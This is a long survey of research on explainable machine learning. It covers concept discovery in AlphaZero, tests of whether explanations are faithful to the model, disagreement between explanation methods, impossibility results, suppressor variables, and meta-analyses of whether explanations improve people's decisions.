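Some researchers want to learn from models better than people at their task. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. People who studied its games noticed habits, such as advancing the pawns at the edges of the board, but could only describe patterns in terms they already had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked.

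They assumed that each concept corresponds to a vector $v$, a list of weights on the values in one layer of AlphaZero's network. For each concept they solved

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that the constraints for the concept hold}$$

$\|v\|_1$ adds up the sizes of all the weights, so making it small sets most of them to zero and leaves a concise concept. AlphaZero also searches possible future moves before it plays. The method uses these searches as well as the network, so it can find concepts behind plans that last several moves.

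The researchers then discarded most candidates using two filters. A concept had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. It also had to be teachable, meaning that another AI agent could learn and use it. They then selected chess positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and continue attacking on the king's side of the board, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to prepare a regrouping on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

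Four top grandmasters, including former world champions, tried to solve positions like this, then saw AlphaZero's moves for example positions and tried again. All four became better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and their comments indicated they understood its plans. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas usually apply in which positions, while AlphaZero combines ideas more freely.

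Four people are too few to be sure that the teaching worked. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved. They were also compared only with their own earlier results, so ordinary practice could explain some of the improvement. And because they learned from examples, not from a description of the concept, they might have gained as much from seeing AlphaZero's moves in any set of instructive positions. A second group that studied positions chosen without the method would help to settle this. Players who agree with AlphaZero more often in puzzles also may not win more games.

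Even so, the study goes further than most work on explanation, because it measured whether experts could afterwards do something they couldn't do before. Such knowledge is unusually easy to check in chess, since anyone can test a plan by playing it out against a strong program. Checking it takes more work in biology. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe earlier research in which a classifier predicted splice sites in gene sequences, and an explanation identified the short patterns that decided its predictions. Patterns like these can narrow down what to study next, but only further research can establish whether they matter in the cell.

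Published successes in industry are harder to find. Srinivas recalls that his favourite paper at the 2023 workshop on practical uses of explanations improved the manufacture of solar cells, but it was one of few standouts. He and his co-organisers wondered whether they were missing other successes by companies and applied scientists, so they decided to ask people who used explanations.

### What practitioners report

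Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed people in industry for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). They found that most explanations in use went to machine-learning engineers debugging their own models, not to the people the models affected.

The later survey, which Moshkovitz and colleagues published in 2026, is more favourable to explanations than the rest of their paper. Of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations, 15 (44.1%) said the explanations had helped significantly with their goals, 11 (32.4%) said they had helped moderately, and only one said they hadn't helped at all. The most common goals were understanding patterns in data and increasing trust, each named by 58.8%, followed by debugging at 52.9%. Complying with regulations was mentioned by 8.8%. The audience was mostly expert. Of the respondents, 61.8% had produced explanations for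 people in machine learning, 50% for specialists in other subjects and 29.4% for non-experts.

Twenty-four of the respondents worked in academia and only six in industry, so the survey reveals little about unpublished successes inside companies.

A larger problem is that 44.1% of respondents didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. As for the checks they had done, 44.1% said they had compared explanations with expert knowledge, 35.3% had used a quantitative measure and 11.8% had run a user study. Eight people had not checked correctness, and five of them had assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations. This assumption is especially unhelpful in debugging, where an explanation can be useful because it is unexpected, as the heat map of the watermark was.

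Another nine respondents had used only interpretable models. Seven said these had helped significantly, and two said moderately. This fits Rudin's view that interpretable models are more useful, but nine people are far too few to establish it.

Experts can also be satisfied with explanations they have misunderstood. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues found that data scientists trusted and misused explanation tools whose output they had misread. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite this as a reason for caution about their own survey. It also complicates the argument of Bordt and colleagues that explanations are best left to experts, since even people who work with data every day can misread them.

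### Testing each method on a particular use

If neither a striking example nor a satisfied user is enough, developers need another way to choose a method. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, recommend a procedure with three steps:

1. Define a specific use case together with people who know the work. "Debugging" is too broad, but a developer could ask whether a method reveals that a classifier recognises tennis rackets by the players holding them.
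2. Choose methods that might help, along with alternatives that involve no explanation.
3. Compare them, starting with cheap tests to eliminate weak candidates and finishing with real users.

They applied it to assigning reviewers to conference submissions. A model suggests suitable reviewers for each paper, and an organiser picks one, usually in a hurry. The researchers worked with Nihar Shah, an expert on peer review, to design a simpler task in which participants matched a summary to one of several articles. Some participants saw only the model's scores, while others also saw passages highlighted by standard explanation methods.

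People who saw these highlights made worse decisions than people who saw only the scores, though most of them believed the highlights were helpful. In one example, SHAP did not clearly highlight a passage about rising river levels, the detail that distinguished the right article from the others. The researchers then built a tool for this task that highlights passages in the article similar to the summary, and people who used it did better than those who saw only the scores.

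The new tool compares two texts and does not explain the model. The procedure can therefore lead a developer to abandon explanations, which is a reason to include other options from the start. A trial with professional fraud analysts also found no benefit from standard explanations. Neither experiment tested debugging, so the results don't contradict the watermark case.

User studies take a lot of time, so Chen and Talwalkar also describe a quicker first test. Researchers train a second model to do the user's task with the same information the user would have, including the explanation. If this model is no more accurate with the explanation than without it, the explanation probably contains little that would help. In the fraud case, the test's results matched the disappointing results from the analysts. The test cannot replace a user study, because a model may be able to use information that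 people misread.

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) drew on their experience of more than a hundred projects to identify five possible uses for explanations in government, and rated the evidence for each. One of their examples is a system that predicts which police officers are most likely to be involved in misconduct or unjustified force, so that the department can offer counselling or change their duties. The table gives their ratings for post-hoc explanations of individual predictions.

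| Use | Who needs the explanation | What it could reveal about the police system | Evidence in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Developers | The model uses the result of an investigation that would not be known at the time of a real prediction | Some |
| Adoption | Senior officers | Which factors generally raise an officer's risk score | None yet |
| Deciding whether to act | Internal affairs staff | A high score rests on irrelevant factors and may be wrong | None yet |
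| Choosing what to do | Internal affairs staff | An officer has had many stressful call-outs and may need different duties | None yet |
| Recourse | The officer concerned | A record is wrong, or a change would lower the score | Some |

Debugging was one of only two uses with any supporting evidence. Its rating relied on demonstrations such as those by Ribeiro and colleagues and the asthma example, which came from an interpretable model. No use received the top rating, which required a well-designed user study showing that people achieved better results. In a 2023 revision, the researchers still gave no use the top rating, and they lowered recourse to the level of the uses without evidence because they had found no user studies of it.

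Amarasinghe and colleagues want future studies to use a real policy problem, real data and the people who do the job, and to include a comparison group that receives no explanations. They object to replacing those people with volunteers recruited online, who lack a caseworker's experience.

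## Whether explanations describe the model correctly

A developer who suspects that her classifier relies on a watermark can paste the watermark onto other pictures and see whether its predictions change. A loan applicant, or an official who must approve a lender's model, often cannot run such experiments and must trust the explanation. Its faithfulness to the model then matters a great deal, and experiments and proofs since 2018 have cast doubt on that faithfulness.

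### How researchers measure faithfulness

Researchers have struggled to quantify faithfulness. The most common test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much worse the model performs. The version for images, called pixel flipping, removes or obscures pixels in order of their supposed importance. If the explanation is right, performance should fall quickly. Another version retrains the model without the top inputs, which requires access to the training process and tests a different model than the one being explained.

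Removal tests can fail even on simple rules. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who owns a house or has large savings, and an applicant has both. Removing either one doesn't change the approval, so the test would count each as unimportant, although together they are the whole reason for it. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes this flaw in tests of explanations for models that classify graphs, such as diagrams of molecules. She adds that many measures proposed for evaluating saliency maps have also proved unreliable.

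*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) points out that faithfulness has many competing definitions. It also notes that a removal test is itself a feature attribution method, because it scores each input by how much removing it hurts the model's performance. A good faithfulness score may therefore mean only that the explanation method and the test work in similar ways.

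### Heat maps from untrained networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced a way to test explanations without knowing the correct explanation. They took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the layer nearest the output, until nothing it had learned remained. At each stage they redrew the saliency map and compared it with the original, since a map that depends on what the network has learned should change.

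In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorise them. The network got more than 95% of the training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The table gives the results of the random-weights test.

| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
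|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the derivative of the score for each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Combines the patterns found by a late layer according to their effect on the score | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Takes derivatives but drops negative values on the way back through the network | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the previous two maps together | Almost no change |
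| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value | Signs change, but the object's outline stays |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up derivatives on the way from a blank image to the real one | Signs change, but the object's outline stays |

The last two methods still show the digit's outline because both multiply by the pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has the value zero, so the product there is zero whatever the weights are.

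Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps. A person who sees a bird's outline highlighted may take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird, when the map mostly reflects the photograph.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the task. It used pictures containing more than one object, and trained one model to name the shape in a picture and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. It highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. When a picture contains only one object, there is little else for a map to highlight. Chaszczewicz concludes that a failed test means that, for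 some combinations of method and task, the network's design is enough to produce a convincing picture. It does not prove that the method ignores the weights in general.

Many other methods pass the test of randomizing the model's weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the maps changed for every method it tested that did not alter the derivatives during backpropagation. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) each introduced a new way of making saliency maps and reported that its maps changed substantially. But passing does not show that a method describes the model correctly, because a program that used the weights to scatter dots at random over the picture would also pass.

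### Models that hide their bias

LIME and SHAP test a model on altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real case, and a model may not treat these the way it treats real people. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this weakness to build models that decided real cases by race or gender alone, but whose explanations ranked a harmless feature as most important.

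The tests used data on defendants, violent crime in different communities, and German loan applicants. LIME ranked the harmless feature above the sensitive one in every test case from the first two datasets and in 91% of the loan cases. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. It ranked another feature above the sensitive one in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the models designed to fool it reproduced the original biased decisions only 75% to 91% of the time.

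An honest lender's explanations may still be right, but if a company has a reason to hide discrimination, an auditor cannot treat a reassuring explanation from LIME or SHAP as proof that the model is fair. The auditor would do better to compare the model's decisions about real people in different groups, because any discrimination that affects people has to occur in those decisions. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a technical defence, but auditors would still need to make that comparison.

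The experiments covered only methods that run the model on altered inputs. Slack and colleagues also cite research by Dombrowski and colleagues on saliency maps, in which changing a picture too slightly for people to notice could alter its map arbitrarily.

### When methods disagree

Two methods can give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They expected the same features to rank highest, in the same order and with the same signs, but did not mind if the numbers differed, since methods use different scales.

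Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|\,\text{top}(E_a,k) \cap \text{top}(E_b,k)\,|}{k}$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the two explanations, and $\text{top}(E,k)$ is the set of $k$ features with the largest attributions in $E$, ignoring sign. Suppose one explanation of a loan decision ranks debt first, then income, savings and age, while another ranks debt first, then savings, age and income. The signs match for every feature except debt, which counts against the applicant in one explanation and in her favour in the other. The table compares their top three features, and then their full rankings.

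| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that appear in both lists | 2 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | Top features in the same position | 1 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top features with the same sign | 1 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Top features with the same position and sign | 0 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two full orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.4 |
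| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 4 of 6 |

They then compared six explanation methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases, meaning that the two methods tended to rank features in opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top words. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

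Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. People chose SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, but gradient × input only 7.0% of the time. In about a third of their answers, they cited the method's theory or how recent its paper was. In another third, they said that one explanation matched their intuition better, and in almost a quarter, that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb to settle them, 36% had no way to settle them, and only 14% suggested measuring faithfulness.

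Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. For example, a model might compute $3a + b$ for a case where $a = 1$ and $b = 10$. The gradient is 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so it correctly ranks $a$ first as the feature for which a one-unit change would affect the output more. Gradient × input gives 3 for $a$ and 10 for $b$, so it ranks $b$ first, which is also correct because $b$ contributes more to this total.

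The experiments fit this account. On the COMPAS data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the first two methods disagreed strongly with the other two. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, the gradient and SmoothGrad are identical, and integrated gradients measured from a blank input rank the features the same way as gradient × input. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how the methods are defined. But someone who picks a method because its paper is recent may not know what it measures.

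*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree more about them. This may make explanations less confusing for developers, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are correct, since two methods can make the same mistake.

### What adding up cannot guarantee

SHAP has better mathematical credentials than most methods, which may be one reason people prefer it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that these credentials do not help with some of the questions people use it for. Their theorem applies to every method with two properties. One is completeness, which is the adding-up property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

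$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

Here $\phi_j$ is feature $j$'s share in the output for the case $x$, and the last term is the average output over a comparison group $\mu$, called the baseline. The other property, linearity, requires that if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

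Suppose that someone wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as one feature increases slightly. She looks at the attribution and applies any rule she likes, $h$, to decide. Let $\text{Spec}(h)$ be her lowest chance of being right over all the possible models whose output rises in a particular way, and $\text{Sens}(h)$ her lowest chance over all those whose output falls in a particular way. The theorem states that

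$$\text{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \text{Sens}(h)$$

If she tossed a coin instead, both chances would be 0.5 and the two sides would be equal. No rule based only on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes cases outside that neighbourhood. Second, the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with very different behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

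An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. If a lender's model uses only income, completeness requires income's share to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If both are 0.5, income's share is zero. Her score might still rise or fall steeply with income, because the model's scores for people who earn much more or much less can bring the average to 0.5 either way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, which is an unsafe inference.

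The theorem describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on the networks people train in practice. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They checked whether attributions showed if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, which is a harsh test of methods that people mostly use to find regions.

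Several things remain possible. If a model just adds up weighted inputs, the common attribution methods recover its behaviour correctly. The gradient reliably answers questions about sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, one can simply run the model many times. To find out whether a feature can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$ when it varies within a distance $\delta$, one tries $n$ random values. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

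$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $L$ is the steepest that the model's output can be. If the fraction is 0.1, then 22 runs detect the effect at least 90% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features considered together. For ten pixels of a possible watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough in one realistic setting.

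None of this refutes Lundberg and Lee's proof, which concerns only how to divide the gap between one output and the average output. Readers go wrong when they treat a feature's share of that gap as a prediction of how the output would change if the feature changed.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another limit, this one on feature rankings, and its proof has been verified in Lean, a computer proof checker. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, such as annual salary and monthly pay, equally accurate models can rely on either one. No ranking can then at once be faithful to each model, stay the same across models, and order every pair of inputs. A method could avoid the contradiction by ranking the two inputs as tied. The same problem affects interpretable models, since a scorecard that uses salary may be no better than one that uses monthly pay.

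### An input that helps but predicts nothing

An explanation can also describe a model correctly and still mislead people about the world. The standard example has a target $z$, which the model has to predict, and two inputs:

$$x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

Here $n$ is noise unrelated to the target $z$. The first input is the target plus the noise, and the second is the noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives a perfect model, $x_1 - x_2 = z$. The weight on $x_2$ is −1, equal in size to the weight of 1 on $x_1$, although $x_2$ by itself contains no information about the target. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

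Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) give a medical version in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. A substance in the blood indicates a disease that is equally common in both sexes, but the substance's normal level differs between them. In the table below, the substance is one unit above the patient's normal level if the patient is ill and one unit below it if the patient is healthy.

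| Patient | Normal level for the patient's sex ($x_2$) | Measured level ($x_1$) | Model's output ($x_1 - x_2$) | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 1 | Ill |
| B | 4 | 3 | −1 | Healthy |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | Ill |
| D | 2 | 1 | −1 | Healthy |

A measured level of 3 is ambiguous until the doctor knows the patient's sex. Sex alone is useless for diagnosis, since half the patients of each sex are ill.

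The large weight on $x_2$ correctly describes the model. If a clerk enters patient B's normal level as 2 instead of 4, the model changes its output from healthy to ill. But a doctor who sees that sex has a large weight may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex. She would also be wrong to expect that changing a patient's normal level would change the diagnosis, because the measured level would move with it and the difference between them would stay the same.

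A regulator who sees the large weight on sex could make an even worse mistake by having that input removed. The model could then no longer correct for the different normal levels, so it would tend to predict illness more often in the sex with the higher level, even though both are ill equally often. Haufe and colleagues note that a model may use a protected characteristic to remove its influence from the output.

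SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations can violate the association property that Haufe and colleagues proposed because of suppressors. Wilming and colleagues showed mathematically in 2023 that gradients and integrated gradients also give weight to suppressors. Removal tests do not detect the problem. Removing $x_2$ makes the predictions worse, so an explanation that highlights it scores well for faithfulness.

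Interpretable models offer no escape. The example is about as simple as a model can be, and Haufe and colleagues report the same problem for additive models like the one Caruana's team used for pneumonia. Anyone who wants to learn about the disease from a model also has to know how its inputs are related. The Pattern method takes this into account by measuring how each input varies together with the model's output. For $x_2$ the result is

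$$\text{Cov}(x_2,\; x_1 - x_2) = \text{Cov}(n, z) = 0$$

so it gives the suppressor no importance. That is the right answer for the doctor, but a developer who used it to decide which inputs the model could do without would delete one that it needs.

### Benchmarks with known answers

In a 2021 benchmark, Wilming and colleagues trained simple classifiers on synthetic images in which some pixels carried information about the label and others, called suppressors, contained only a distracting pattern. Most of the explanation methods they tested, including LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, could not distinguish the informative pixels from the suppressors.

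More recent benchmarks use harder material. In their 2026 review, Haufe and colleagues describe tests on images that require non-linear models, on texts balanced by gender, and on the brain scans with artificial lesions. Newer versions of Pattern that work with non-linear models have done better than older methods in some of these tests. They also report a controlled study in which explanation methods mostly highlighted visually striking features, whether those features were informative, distracting, or absent from the training data.

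Most of these benchmarks define the correct answer by the data, so they penalise a map that accurately shows a model relying on a suppressor. This makes them good tests of whether a map helps a doctor understand a disease, but poor tests of whether it helps a developer understand a model. The preference for striking features is harder to excuse this way, because a network could not have learned anything from features absent from its training.

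### Claims that a test can settle

The explanations that hold up best make a specific claim that someone can check, as counterfactual explanations do. Different claims need different tests.

| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| A slightly higher income would raise this applicant's score | Raise the income slightly and run the model |
| The watermark made the model label this picture "horse" | Remove the watermark, then paste it onto other pictures |
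| Income accounts for 0.375 of the gap between this output and the average | Recalculate the share for a stated comparison group |
| The model does not discriminate by race | Compare its decisions about real people of different races who are otherwise alike |
| Sex is related to the disease | Study patients, since the model alone cannot answer this |

Testing a whole method takes more work. Suppose its inventors say its heat maps show which parts of a picture a model relies on. Independent researchers could train some models that rely on a known cue and others that don't, and confirm the difference by editing pictures. They would then give the heat maps to people who don't know which models are which, and count missed cues and false alarms. To pass, the method would have to beat guessing on both kinds of model, with realistic pictures and a scoring rule fixed in advance.

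The experiment with hospital tags on X-rays came close to this design, and the heat maps' main weakness there was false alarms. Passing such a test would show only that a method is faithful for that kind of model and cue. Anyone who wanted to use it on blurred backgrounds or medical records would have to test it again.

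## Whether explanations improve people's decisions in experiments

Even a correct explanation may not help the person who reads it. Researchers have run dozens of user studies on whether explanations improve people's decisions, and the average improvement has been small.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

User studies measure stated trust, reliance and accuracy, which don't always change together. Stated trust is what people say in a questionnaire, for instance that the explanations helped them. Reliance is how often they follow the model's advice, and accuracy is how often their final decisions are right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that research on narrative explanations still focuses on trust and reliance, and seldom tests whether decisions improve.

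Relying more on a model's advice can raise people's accuracy even if they become no better at judging that advice. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person sees each answer and either follows it or gives the opposite one. She can't tell which answers are right, so she follows right and wrong ones equally often. If explanations persuade her to follow 90% of the answers instead of 70%, she gets 74 questions right instead of 62.

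| | Follows 70% of advice | Follows 90% of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she accepts, out of 80 | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong answers she rejects, out of 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Her score, out of 100 | 62 | 74 |

Her score rises by 12 points, so the explanations would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy. But she still scores below the model alone, and she now catches 2 of its 20 errors instead of 6, so the explanations have hurt her performance if her job is to catch those errors.

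More generally, let $p$ be the share of cases the model gets right, $a$ the rate at which she follows right advice and $b$ the rate at which she follows wrong advice. Her accuracy is

$$p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

A person advised by a model beats it only if the errors she corrects outnumber the right answers she rejects. If the model were right in 80 of 100 cases, and she followed 95% of its right answers and only half of its wrong ones, she would get 76 + 10 = 86 right. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a model together do better than either does alone.

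People who see an accurate model's predictions with explanations will usually outscore people who get no help, but the predictions alone may account for the whole improvement. To isolate the effect of the explanations, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same predictions without them.

### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles reporting experiments in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. Because the tasks differed in difficulty, Haag standardised each effect by dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of individual scores within the groups.

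AI with explanations had an effect of 0.52 compared with no support (4,589 participants) and 0.09 compared with AI support without explanations (7,706 participants). The table puts these effects in more familiar terms, assuming that individual scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. This means about two-thirds of people score within 10 points of the average.

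| Comparison | Standardised effect (95% interval) | Average gain | Chance that a random person with explanations outscores a random person without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against no support | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 5.2 points | 64% |
| Against AI-only support | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.9 points | 53% |
| Against AI-only support, low risk of bias | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.5 points | 51% |

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the predictions. Haag and an assistant rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as poorly described random assignment or the removal of participants after the experiment had begun. The effect over AI-only support was 0.28 in high-risk studies but only 0.05 in low-risk ones (last row). The 0.05 is not statistically significant, so the true average could be zero.

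An average near zero could result from some explanations helping a lot and others doing harm. Haag found moderate variation between studies in the comparison with AI-only support, but five unusual results accounted for most of it, and removing them left the average almost unchanged at 0.10. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations that show similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

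The meta-analysis leaves out some possible benefits. It doesn't cover numerical estimates, such as house prices, or experiments in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task and might have learned from them. It also doesn't measure whether explanations saved people time. The AI-only group saw the model's confidence score along with its prediction in only some studies, so explanations were compared with a stronger baseline in those studies than in the others.

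Even the small positive effect may not mean that people got better at judging the advice. An explanation that only makes people follow the advice more often will raise their scores whenever the model is more accurate than they are, as in the example of the 100 questions.

According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a larger meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) note in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

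### Experiments before language models

Early experiments seemed more encouraging, because people with explanations often did much better than people working alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues reexamined those results and found that the model alone would have done better in every case. The table gives four of their examples.

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model and explanations |
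|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% right | 87.0% right | 74.6% right |
| Predicting people's income category | 65% right | 75% right | 73% right |
| Judging the nutritional content of food | 46% right | 75% right | 74% right |
| Predicting house prices | $331,000 average error | $200,000 average error | $232,000 average error |

In the house-price experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people the most important features in several pricing models. The experiment also bears on Rudin's argument for interpretable models, because people who can follow a model's rule may still not know when to overrule it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, cite it as one of two studies in which people did not make significantly better decisions with an interpretable model than with post-hoc explanations of a black box.

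When a model is far more accurate than a person, the two together can rarely do much better than the model alone. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and models were about equally accurate. They recruited people online to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and to answer logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, compared with 67% of the LSAT questions for people working alone. Participants earned money for each correct answer, and on the reviews they received a bonus for scores too high to reach by copying the model.

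One group worked without the model's help. Another saw the model's answer and its confidence, and the remaining groups also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations highlighted words or phrases that supported the model's answer and, in some groups, those that supported the opposite answer too. For the LSAT questions, an expert wrote the explanations as short arguments, because no automatic method produced reasonable ones at the time. Each group had about 100 people.

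People who saw the model's answer and confidence did better on all three tasks than either the model or people alone. On beer reviews they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the model and 82% for people alone. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. People who also saw the words behind the model's answer were right 88% of the time.

This small difference was the net result of two larger ones. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in an experiment with 257 medical students. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the model was wrong. Most of the model's errors there were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues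 suspect that participants learned from these errors to rely on it less.

On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw expert explanations that adapted to the model's confidence called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. Yet the explanations did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. Chen and Talwalkar's participants similarly believed in highlights that were making their decisions worse.

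With 100 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect a standardised effect of about 0.4, far above the average Haag found, so a non-significant result from one such study can't rule out a small benefit. But people's scores on the beer reviews varied by only 5 or 6 percentage points, so the study would probably have detected a gain of more than two or three points.

One possible reason for overreliance is that people don't think much about the explanations. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reduced overreliance with "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about the task, for example by having them give their own answer before they see the model's. Fok and Weld point out that such methods take time and effort, and that people may like them less.

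Vasconcelos and colleagues looked at the effort it takes to check an explanation. If checking takes as much work as solving the problem, a sensible person may skip it and accept the answer. In their maze-solving task, explanations that highlighted a path did help people, because following a marked path is much quicker than searching for one.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that, in general, an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. Suppose a model predicts that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the model or solve the maze herself. If the model also draws a path, she can trace it, accept the answer if the path is clear, and search for herself only if it runs into a wall. She can then do better than the model, even if the model is less accurate than she is.

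The same style of explanation can let people verify a model's answer in one task but not in another. If a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can quickly confirm it. But when a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer went on to pan the film. To find out, she has to read the whole review, as she would have without the model.

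On this theory, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than the previous section might suggest. A model might find the path through a maze by one method and justify it by another, and the path would be just as easy to check. But if a model predicts that someone will commit another crime, even a perfectly faithful list of the features it used won't let people verify the prediction, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. In most of these experiments, explanations likewise give people little help in checking the model's answer.

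Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, the person and model together did not beat the better of the two alone. In the other eight they did, but in three of those, recommendations with confidence scores and no explanations were also enough to achieve this. The remaining five were the only results in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanations let people verify the model's recommendations.

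The match is impressive, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known, and some of their judgements are debatable. They count a quiz experiment as one of the five successes, but Bansal and colleagues, including both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among those without complementary performance, noting that the study did not report the model's exact score.

A prediction made in advance would be a better test, and Fok and Weld offer one. Suppose a person is shown a maze with three exits, and a model is used to pick the exit with the shortest route. They expect that drawing only the route to that exit will not help her, since she can't tell whether another exit is closer, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit should help, because she can compare them.

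Fok and Weld also question how overreliance is usually counted. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and a model 99.999% of the time. If she follows the model when it is wrong, most studies record overreliance, although following it was clearly sensible. Fok and Weld would instead judge her reliance by whether she goes with whichever is more likely to be right, her own judgment or the model's. By that standard, the person in the example of the 100 questions who can't tell good advice from bad should follow all of it.

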